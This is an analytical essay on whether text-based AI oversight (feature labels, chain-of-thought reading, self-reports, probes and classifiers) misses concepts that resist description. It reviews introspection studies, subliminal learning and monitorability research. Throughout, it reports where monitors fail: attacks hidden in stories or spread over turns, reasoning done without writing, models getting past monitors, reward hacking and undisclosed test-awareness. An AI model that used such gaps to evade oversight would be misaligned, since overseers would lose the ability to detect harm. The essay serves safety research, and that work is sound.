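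Some of the odd synonyms may come from the words the vectors were copied from before training. The vector for "short" began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The vector for flattery began as "single", and its synonyms included "unique". "Accurate" itself closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so a starting word can affect the model in ways that have little to do with the new word's training.

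### What a new word leaves unsolved

A model can also learn to use a new word without being able to explain it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, taught three open models a word for reckless advice about extreme sports, starting from the vector for "thing". The models then correctly judged whether an answer showed the concept, and which of two answers showed more of it, at least 93% of the time. Africa and Holmes also asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym. Qwen most often answered "imbalance", though it sometimes gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma most often answered "understand", and OLMo most often answered "entity".

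Allowing only one-word answers severely limited what the three models could say. Still, they could recognise the concept but mostly failed to describe it, as with features that can be learned from examples but not described. A gap in the English vocabulary can't be the cause here, because the word "reckless" was available to all three.

Learning a word well doesn't guarantee that it will have the same effect every time, either. Africa and Holmes taught Qwen several versions of a word that means cheating on a programming problem with code that passes only the visible test. With each version, Qwen scored between 90% and 98% on questions about the concept. The researchers then used each version as a label while training the model on examples of cheating, hoping it would cheat only when the label was present. Without the label, the model still cheated on 4% to 14% of new problems, depending on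 the version.

Two people who learn a word for a feature from the same examples may still apply it differently. Suppose each picks the right image in 85% of new pairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. If they make the same mistakes, they will always agree, and if their mistakes never coincide, they will agree on only 70%. Researchers who want to know whether people use a word the same way therefore have to compare people's choices with each other as well as with the feature.

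People learn most ordinary words from examples too, and correct one another as they learn. When a word names a feature of a network, they can settle any disagreement by running the network on the disputed input. This gives the word a fixed reference, which "green" and "grue" lacked in Goodman's example. But each run settles only one case and doesn't show why the network responded.

### Can a model state a rule it has learned?

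*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) was an early test of whether models could state the rules they applied. The models saw strings of words labelled according to simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". On the three rules that each model applied best, Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3, stated the rule correctly 1% of the time, GPT-3 7% and GPT-4 72%. Extra training taught GPT-3 to apply ten rules with over 90% accuracy, but it stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten. It did better when it only had to choose between two written rules, much as people found it easier to recognise the rules for grammatical letter strings than to write them down.

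GPT-4 could see the examples while stating the rule, so it may have worked out the rule from them, as an outsider would. A rule that fits the examples can also differ from the true one. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), GPT-4 very consistently reported the rules it appeared to use to sort objects. But when the true rule required a quantifier such as "all" or "some", it approximated the rule with complicated combinations of simpler conditions.

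Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method. They trained models on a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about it without showing them any examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same three settings with open models. The models' answers matched their training 100% of the time for taking financial risks and 85% for writing insecure code. For a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word, the figures were 66% and 56%, depending on the word. Many of the questions offered a choice, such as "risk or safety", so a guess would often have been right.

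The training may also have made the model more likely to choose risky options and to call itself risky, without the second depending on the first. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made this less likely by teaching something more detailed. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each character prefers the option with the higher total

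*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅,

where each *a* is a property of the option, such as ceiling height, and the weights *w* are random. The models saw only choices, never weights. The weights they reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with those they were actually using, as estimated from their choices. For models without this training, the correlations were close to zero, so common sense can't explain the result. After training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. People find it hard to explain how they combine dimensions with no common unit, so on this kind of concept a model's own account may be more informative than a person's.

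A model can learn such weights well before it can report them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 only on choices and tested it during training.

| Training steps | Correlation between target weights and those in its choices | Correlation between weights in its choices and those it reported |
|---|---|---|
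| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. The researchers think the difference depends on where a network stores what it has learned. Removing parts of the added training layer by layer suggested that the weights had moved to earlier layers by the time the reports became accurate. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 layers of a smaller model, its reports improved markedly. If they are right, a model may fail to describe something because the parts that produce language can't access it, even though a short description exists.

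Researchers can also train models to report what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave known behaviours to hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one add-on that made each copy describe its own. Without the add-on, Qwen3 models of three sizes described such behaviours less than 10% of the time. With it, the largest did so 77% of the time for behaviours not used to train the add-on. The researchers also tested a model that exploits biases in the system that scores its answers. With the add-on, it described 16 of 52 specific behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the goal behind them. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study likewise explained individual moves without describing what the moves had in common.

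Models are much worse at describing tendencies that nobody deliberately taught them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how they would behave in nine sets of tests. The average correlation between their answers and their actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28. The models' answers therefore seemed to reflect general knowledge about AI more than self-knowledge.

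Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, applied a version of the substitution test to whole sets of preferences. Ten models described themselves, and other models read the descriptions before answering 110 questions about preferences. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, unrelated models scored about 0.89 and two runs of the same model scored 0.979. Reading the description did not raise the score on average. Reading a full list of the described model's answers raised it to about 0.96, but reading 30 of its answers to other questions didn't help.

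That last result suggests that the descriptions may not be the only problem. If neither a description nor a sample of answers lets another model predict the rest, the preferences may have no compact pattern to convey. The other 30 questions may also have been poor examples, because models tended to change their answers to them when the options swapped places. When researchers gave a model explicit preferences in a short text, its self-description produced a gain of 0.185, almost as large as the 0.198 from the text itself.

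### Learning a trait from meaningless data

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

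People probably can't describe what distinguishes a cat-loving teacher's numbers from others, or learn to tell them apart from examples. Nobody appears to have tested whether they can learn it, but the lists contain nothing obvious to notice. The student can learn from the numbers because it shares the teacher's starting weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

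The effect is fragile, at least in open models. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the test left out the standard instructions that the student had seen in training. The effect also depended on the size of the add-on being trained, and disappeared when training could change all of the student's weights. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that a small set of tokens carries most of the signal. The best way to find them is to look for places where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers, which requires access to those other teachers.

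The trait is easy to describe, and Egan and colleagues found a way to recover it without knowing what to look for. They had one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks, trained a separate student on each, and compared the changes in the students' weights. The trait should change every student in much the same way, while the skills differ between tasks. The method therefore favours directions in which the average change is large and the students differ little. Suppose three students change by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 along the trait's direction, and by 9, 1 and 5 along a skill's. The skill has the higher average, but dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives 300 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill.

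When the researchers amplified the direction they found, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to recognise what has changed in the model's behaviour. A love of owls is easy to recognise, but a trait with no familiar name could be much harder.

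## Does oversight that reads explanations systematically miss some concepts?

Many tools for overseeing an AI model produce text for a person or another model to read. If some concepts are hard to put into words, several of these tools could miss the same ones, and adding another tool of the same type would not help. Whether this happens depends on several separate claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

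### Where text could lose a concept

*Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Overseers can use at least five kinds of text in this work, and each could miss a concept in a different way.

An overseer searches feature labels for words such as "deception" and opens the features that match. If a relevant feature has a vague or wrong label, the search doesn't find it, and no one sees its exemplars.

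Other tools translate a model's activity into words. Natural language autoencoders write a few short snippets, while some tools produce only single tokens. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an early version of one such single-token tool, the J++ lens, which finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors, partly because it filters out tokens that seem spurious. A concept that matches no token could appear only as a mixture of loosely related ones. Some of those tokens might look as odd as "lack" did when Gemma offered it as a synonym for single-sentence answers, so a filter could remove them.

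An overseer may also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that models with some network designs have to write out any reasoning that doesn't fit into a single pass through the network. A concept that the model uses within one pass doesn't have to appear in the text. Even when the concept affects a written step, the model may write only the result, such as "this move looks better", without the reason.

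Human raters often judge an answer partly by the justification that comes with it. A model could choose an answer by weighing many properties and then justify it with the two or three that have names. The justification might be true but incomplete, and raters would have no reason to ask for more. It may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own state changed with cues in the surrounding wording, even when the change in wording had no bearing on the task.

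Finally, developers write rules of conduct and may have a model criticise its own answers against them. These rules can forbid only what the developers could name. A broad rule against manipulation covers more, but its effect depends on what the model counts as manipulation, and the model's concept may differ from the developers' in cases that nobody has discussed.

### The argument in premises

The worry about these five kinds of text starts from three premises.

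1. Some of the concepts inside a model drive its behaviour.
2. Some of those concepts are hard to describe.
3. Overseers see only descriptions.

If a poor description is as bad as none, overseers miss some of the concepts that drive the model's behaviour. This is a fairly weak conclusion, because every form of oversight misses something. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading models' written reasoning, while accepting that this "allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed". We need two more premises to show that the misses are systematic and dangerous.

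4. The harder a concept is to describe, the more often overseers miss it.
5. Some of the concepts that overseers miss for this reason lead to harm.

By changing a model's activity, researchers have shown that some of its internal concepts drive its behaviour. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and substituted a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The test is convincing because the swap would probably have produced some other answer if the first feature had not represented Texas.

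However, an experimenter has to predict what should happen, which is harder for a concept that has no name than for one like Texas. The clearest demonstrations therefore involve describable concepts, and the evidence for other concepts is weaker. Colin and colleagues studied only features that mattered for a vision network's classifications, yet people disagreed about how to describe many of them. At least in image recognition, a feature can be important to the network's output and still be hard to describe.

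Whether some of these concepts are hard to describe depends on which labels are meant, the ones overseers have today or the best anyone could write. They are clearly hard to describe with today's labels, since readers of Neuronpedia's default labels did only somewhat better than guessing. But readers did far better with the best descriptions, so good labels can recover much of what the default ones lose.

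On the second reading, the premise is that even good labels would leave something out. AlphaZero's chess concepts and a few visual features may be examples, but nobody has tested them against the best description that several people could produce. The argument looks stronger than it is if it uses evidence of bad labels to support a conclusion about indescribable concepts.

Overseers currently see more than descriptions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions as well as its reasoning text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. The first layer uses probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property directly in a model's activity. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and people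 respond to what these find.

A probe can detect a property that nobody has described, but training one requires labeled examples, so somebody must already have noticed the property. A more accurate premise would be that overseers usually learn of an unfamiliar concept inside a model by reading about it. The argument still holds with this premise, but it applies mainly to discovering concepts and much less to monitoring for concepts that overseers already know.

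### When are misses systematic?

Nobody appears to have measured whether overseers more often miss concepts that are harder to describe. A fair test would need a measure of describability that is separate from the label overseers read, such as how well people can recognize a feature from the best of many descriptions. It would then count how often overseers miss the feature when they have only its ordinary label. Classing a feature as hard to describe because that label scored badly would make the test circular, since both measurements would depend on the quality of the same label.

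Explanations can also systematically miss concepts for reasons unrelated to language. Natural language autoencoders tend to leave out whatever does little to help reconstruct the model's activity, even if it is easy to put into words. Labels may also miss rare concepts, because labellers see few examples of them. If rare concepts are also harder to describe, it will be difficult to tell which property causes the misses.

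Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues more generally that a language model's words may always misrepresent what happens inside it, because the model computes with numbers and converts them to and from language only at its input and output, losing information each time. Mickens concludes that security measures that rely on these words "can never be completely sound", and counts among these measures probes for properties that people have defined in words, written reasoning, and self-criticism against written rules.

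This is a good reason not to treat text as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that misses are common or that they fall on one type of concept. A method that failed at random once in a million cases would be unsound in this sense. Mickens would respond that security depends on the worst case, because one failure can be enough. That is a fair reason to add safeguards that don't depend on a model's words, but it isn't evidence that oversight misses hard-to-describe concepts more often than others.

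An invented example shows how much the answer depends on premises 4 and 5. A model has 10,000 features, and 20 of them lead to harm. The table shows how many of those 20 the overseers miss, depending on how many can be described and how good the overseers are at noticing each type.

| What overseers notice | Missed if 80% of the harmful features are describable | Missed if 40% are |
|---|---|---|
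| Every describable feature and no others | 4 | 12 |
| 90% of describable features and 30% of the others | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 78% of both | 4.4 | 4.4 |

In the top row, which assumes the argument is correct, the number of misses triples when the share of describable features halves. In the bottom row, overseers still miss some harmful features, but not systematically, because whether they miss a feature does not depend on whether people can describe it.

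Average scores would not show which column is right. If labels worked for 40% of the 20 features that matter instead of 80%, they would fail for eight more features, or 0.08% of the 10,000. A developer could correctly report that labels work for about 80% of all features without knowing how well they work for those 20.

The share of features that overseers miss can also differ from the share of harmful plans they miss. Suppose a harmful plan uses three of the 20 features, and noticing any one of them is enough to expose it. If the three are chosen at random, the chance that overseers miss all of them is 0.35% when they miss four of the 20 features and 19% when they miss 12. But real plans would not use features at random. A plan built around one unnamed concept may use other unnamed concepts, which would make it easier to overlook than these figures suggest.

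### Why the danger may be smaller than it looks

Many of the behaviours overseers worry about have ordinary names. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. People have had thousands of years to find words for lying, stealing and hiding, and a model trained on their writing has probably learned those words along with the concepts.

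There is some direct evidence for this. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The company built probes that detect this signal. Natural language autoencoders have also surfaced signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it, although the interpretation of those signs is disputed. Reward hacking and suspicion of being tested are both relevant to safety, and both can be described in a short phrase.

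But researchers look for concepts they can name, so we can learn little from successes of this kind about concepts they can't name. Goodfire's researchers had to know what reward hacking was to build a probe for it. The term is fairly new. AI researchers needed it because they kept seeing models exploit scoring systems, which suggests that people can name a harmful pattern once they notice its effects. It also suggests that a label search would have missed reward hacking before it had a name.

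A rough description of a feature may be enough for an overseer to decide that the feature deserves a closer look. For example, while auditing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers read descriptions that treated an English-speaking user as Russian, and traced the problem to training data in which only half of each exchange had been translated.

Rough labels create extra work for reviewers. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 features have labels that sound vaguely worrying, and that 18 of the 20 harmful ones are among them. One person could check all 500 in ten hours at the pace of Kim and colleagues' experts, who got through about 100 in two hours. With a million features and the same proportions, the job would take 1,000 hours, which is still possible for a team. Rough labels therefore weaken the argument considerably, provided that harmful features get labels that sound worrying,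 since reviewers would not check a feature whose label sounds harmless.

Behavioural tests can detect a problem without a description of its cause, just as an engineer can discover that a bridge sways too much without knowing why. If a concept leads a model to delete files or leak passwords, a test can record that. But someone still has to decide what to measure, and the harm has to occur during the test. In AISI's tests, recent models also got past some monitors more often than earlier ones did.

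Some harms would be too small to notice in any single conversation. Suppose an assistant's phrasing raises the share of people who choose one product over another from 50% to 51%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular assistant has that many conversations, but someone would have to suspect that its phrasing affects that particular choice, then compare the choices of people who read different phrasings.

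### Strategy, taste and subtle influence

Expert strategy is the best-documented area where concepts, such as the ideas that link AlphaZero's moves, often lack names. An AI agent running a business could be equally hard to follow. Each purchase might have a sensible justification, while together the purchases make the company dependent on a single supplier. A reviewer who approved every justification would miss this strategy, even though it is easy to describe once someone has noticed it.

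Models can have similar difficulty describing themselves. With the add-on from Shenoy and colleagues, a model could report some of the tricks it used to exploit a scoring system but never the goal behind them, although that goal was describable. A text-based method may therefore miss an overall pattern more easily than its parts, even when ordinary words can describe both.

People also struggle to put their taste into words, and a reader may reliably prefer one paragraph to another without being able to say why. A model trained on many such choices could learn a preference that none of the raters could have written down as a rule, and then reward that preference when it scores other models. Asking the model to describe the preference might not help, since the self-descriptions that Babu and colleagues tested did not, on average, help predict a model's choices.

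Even the person affected by a subtle influence may be unable to name it. Ludwig and Mullainathan, for example, used an algorithm to find a link between defendants' grooming and judges' decisions. If a model learned which details of tone or layout make people agree with it, a reviewer looking for threats, flattery or false statements might find nothing wrong.

These cases make premise 5 plausible but don't establish it. AlphaZero's concepts are harmless outside chess, and the business and the persuasive model are invented. There seems to be no documented case of a harmful concept in a deployed model that people could learn from examples but not describe. Such a case would be hard to document because a researcher would probably have to describe the concept to write it up.

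### When a label wrongly reassures

A confident but wrong description, such as "court" for a concept that covers legal language in general, can lead an overseer to stop investigating, whereas a missing description at least shows them where to look.

Šekrst and Geld worry about how people outside the field will use such text. A regulator who has read that a tool reveals a model's true thoughts may accept its output as fact, and take the absence of anything suspicious as proof that nothing is wrong. How reassuring that absence is depends on how often the tool finds problems that exist.

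Suppose overseers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful goal, and that their tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool mentions such goals 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If it mentions them only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 13%. Agents that used natural language autoencoders to look for a hidden motive succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. At that rate, the chance would fall only to about 18%. If the tool is much better at finding goals that are easy to describe, the remaining risk comes mostly from goals that are hard to describe, and the average success rate makes the tool seem more reassuring than it is.

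### Unwritten reasoning is not the same as unwritable concepts

Three reports from late 2026 conclude that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful to overseers. Their conclusion matters to anyone who relies on text for oversight, but the reports provide little evidence about concepts that are hard to describe.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measured how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Some changes in network design improved reasoning without writing. So did lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

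perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and training on text written by other models could both increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call their two measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

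The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a model's perplexity is strongly correlated with its ability to work without written steps. If so, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the main stage of training is meant to lower perplexity.

AISI's December 2 report found that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models could do without writing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the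 models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason the company's interpretability team now works more on monitoring models' internal activity.

The model answered the mathematics problems without writing out its steps, but this is no evidence that the steps can't be described. A student who spends 40 minutes on one of AISI's problems can write out every step, so a valid solution can be described, though the model may have reached the answer another way. Similarly, a person can multiply 17 by 6 without paper, using steps they could write down.

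Training can also bring some missing information back. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, and their colleagues rewarded models for written reasoning that was informative about their own output. They measured this with mutual information:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it.

If a reader initially thinks a safe and an unsafe answer are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one of them 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning conveyed 0.53 bits. The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe answers from models whose reasoning the researchers had not degraded. The models could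 therefore have written down at least some of the information missing from their reasoning.

A model might also write thousands of clear words while relying at one point on a judgment that it can't explain. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for monitoring written reasoning: the text must (1) exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, (2) be readable, (3) reflect the model's actual computation, (4) let a monitor catch harm, and (5) tell the monitor more than the model's actions do. The text could meet the first two conditions even if the model used a concept it can't put into words. That would violate the third, but tests for this usually check whether the text mentions an influence that the tester already knows about, and so can name.

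The two problems could still make each other worse. As written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers have more reason to read a model's internal activity, and translating it into words is one of the most practical ways to do that. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses such translations in some of the monitors it runs on its models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If translations become the main safeguard, overseers will be able to recover much of the reasoning that models don't write down, but oversight will depend more than it does now on whether a concept can be described.

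## How can an overseer use a concept that has no good description?

An overseer can monitor for a concept, or change how strongly it affects a model, without a description of it. Google and Anthropic already use probes to look for signs of misuse, although people can describe the kinds of misuse involved. Monitoring without a description still requires correctly labelled examples, and a decision that rests on examples alone is hard to explain to the person it affects.

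### Training a probe

A probe takes in a model's activity on some input and returns a score. In the simplest kind,

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the activation vector, *w* a direction, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the positive examples score high and the negative ones low. The overseer then chooses a threshold and checks every input that scores above it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses.

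A few positive examples may be enough to train a probe for the concept. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equally small number raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05. With 50 or more positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference. The researchers also had a language model write new spam emails based on the real ones. Adding a few helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse again, probably because the probes began to respond to the model's writing style.

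These results are encouraging for rare concepts, but spam is a simple concept for a modern model. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that a model may struggle to write varied examples of a concept at the edge of its abilities.

### Error rates in Gemini and Claude

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares the selected probe with a simple one that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt under written instructions.

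| Test prompts | Error | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
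| Attacks that an AI hid in a story | Miss | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt, because one harmful request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe can therefore do well on inputs like its training examples and fail on others that contain the same concept. The selected probe uses the most suspicious short stretch instead of an average. These results come from test sets, not live traffic, but the research informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

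When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are attacks. At its error rates for short prompts, the selected probe would flag about 91 of them along with 7,000 harmless prompts, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Both companies therefore combine a probe with a check that takes more compute. Kramár and colleagues found that passing the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide.

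*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checked live conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a month from December 2025. Its probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. False alarms were therefore at most 0.05% of the traffic, but the figure doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to get past the system.

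In an earlier test by the same researchers, the scores of two classifiers that read the conversation agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with those of one such classifier. This suggests the probe picked up information the classifiers did not use, though that information may still be easy to describe.

Neither company's results show how well a probe works for a concept without a description. Security experts labelled Google's short attacks, and Anthropic generated its training data from a written set of rules. The second check is also harder without a description, because nobody can write down what a language model should look for. The model would also have to learn from labelled examples, or a person would have to compare each flagged case with examples of the concept.

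### Where do correct labels come from?

If a sparse autoencoder has already isolated the concept as a feature, the overseer can monitor the feature's activation to see where the concept is present, without training a probe. A probe is more useful when the concept is broader than any single feature, or when the overseer wants to find it in another model, which has different directions. Someone then has to label examples to train the probe.

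People who have learned a concept from exemplars could label the examples used to train a probe, but they will make mistakes. If three people each label 85% of examples correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting won't help, and the probe will learn their version of the concept. Testing the probe on held-out examples won't reveal the problem if the same people labelled those too. Kramár and colleagues used expert labels and still suspect that mislabelled examples explain some of their probes' apparent errors.

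Labels can also come from events, for example when a model's decisions turn out to have lost a company money. Nobody has to understand the concept to get these labels, but they arrive late, and there are no labels for harms that nobody notices.

### Showing reviewers exemplars and near misses

A reviewer can also judge a new input by comparing it with a panel of exemplars, which activate the feature, and near misses, which resemble the exemplars but don't activate it. The reviewer decides whether the input belongs with the exemplars, or whether the feature deserves an investigation. The near misses rule out concepts that are too broad. For example, if a feature responds only to dogs, a photograph of a horse in the panel shows that the feature doesn't respond to all animals.

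Examples can mislead an overseer if they all come from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined neurons in BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

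The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones. They also included the top sentences for directions picked at random.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

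Across four datasets, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. Each dataset also fills its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences ranks highest in each.

Similarity among the examples in a panel is weak evidence that a direction represents one concept. Features from sparse autoencoders may mislead less often than single neurons, but reviewers still need to check them. They could study examples from one dataset and then predict how the feature responds to examples from another. If they fail, they have learned something about the first dataset rather than about the feature.

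### Do examples improve people's decisions?

Even accurate examples may omit what a person needs to know. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words that unexpectedly predict whether a product review is positive or negative. "Problems" predicts a positive review because happy customers write phrases such as "without any problems". "Fit" predicts a negative one because people seldom mention fit unless the product doesn't fit.

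The study had 300 participants, 50 in each of six groups. The group without help was right about the direction of these words half the time, no better than guessing. The other five groups saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, typical phrases, a chart of the share of reviews with that word that were positive, the chart with the reviews, or the chart with the phrases. The table shows which aids were significantly better than no help, in the statistical sense.

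| Aid | Judging which way the word points | Also seeing that an AI should rely on it | Giving valid examples of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The study's design put the reviews at a disadvantage, because everyone saw equal numbers of positive and negative ones and so couldn't tell which were more common. Similarly, a panel with equal numbers of exemplars and near misses can teach a reviewer to recognise a feature, but not how often the feature is active or what tends to follow. Adding simple counts would be an easy improvement. The study tested surprising associations with ordinary words, not features that are hard to describe, so its results are more informative about how to design a panel than about how much people can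 learn from one.

Examples can also make people too trusting. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared AI advice alone with advice accompanied by important features, examples or both, in an experiment with 274 people. None of the explanations helped people rely on the advice more appropriately. People shown explanations with examples relied more on wrong advice, although these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. The wider evidence is mixed, as the paper also cites an image-classification study in which examples helped people identify incorrect advice.

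### Training reviewers with feedback

Instead of consulting a panel, a reviewer could train by judging hundreds of inputs and seeing the right answer after each. If the training works, the reviewer can then judge new inputs from memory. Features suit this kind of training because running the network gives the right answer immediately.

But if the network can supply the right answer, it can also do the monitoring. A trained reviewer would be more useful for recognising the concept in text from a model whose activity the overseer can't read. The reviewer might also be better at judging whether the concept is harmful, but running the network gives no feedback on those judgements. Confidence gained from practice at recognising the concept could then carry over to judging harm, which the reviewer has never practised.

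The training also takes time. The best students would need an estimated 52 minutes to match radiologists at detecting hip fractures. At that rate, each reviewer would need about 430 hours to learn 500 features. Some concepts would take longer, and people who learned to detect subtle signs in mammograms had lost most of their gains when tested at least a week later. There seems to be no published study of people trained this way to oversee a language model.

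### Changing a feature's strength

An overseer can also study what a feature does instead of what it responds to. If *a* is the model's activation vector and *d* the feature's direction, the overseer replaces *a* with

*a*′ = *a* + α*d*,

where α is positive to strengthen the feature and negative to weaken it, and then compares the model's outputs with its usual ones. This requires no labels, and the effect may be easy to describe even if the trigger is not. In an invented case, strengthening an unnamed feature makes a purchasing agent favour one supplier. The overseer still can't say which situations activate the feature, but knows enough to investigate it.

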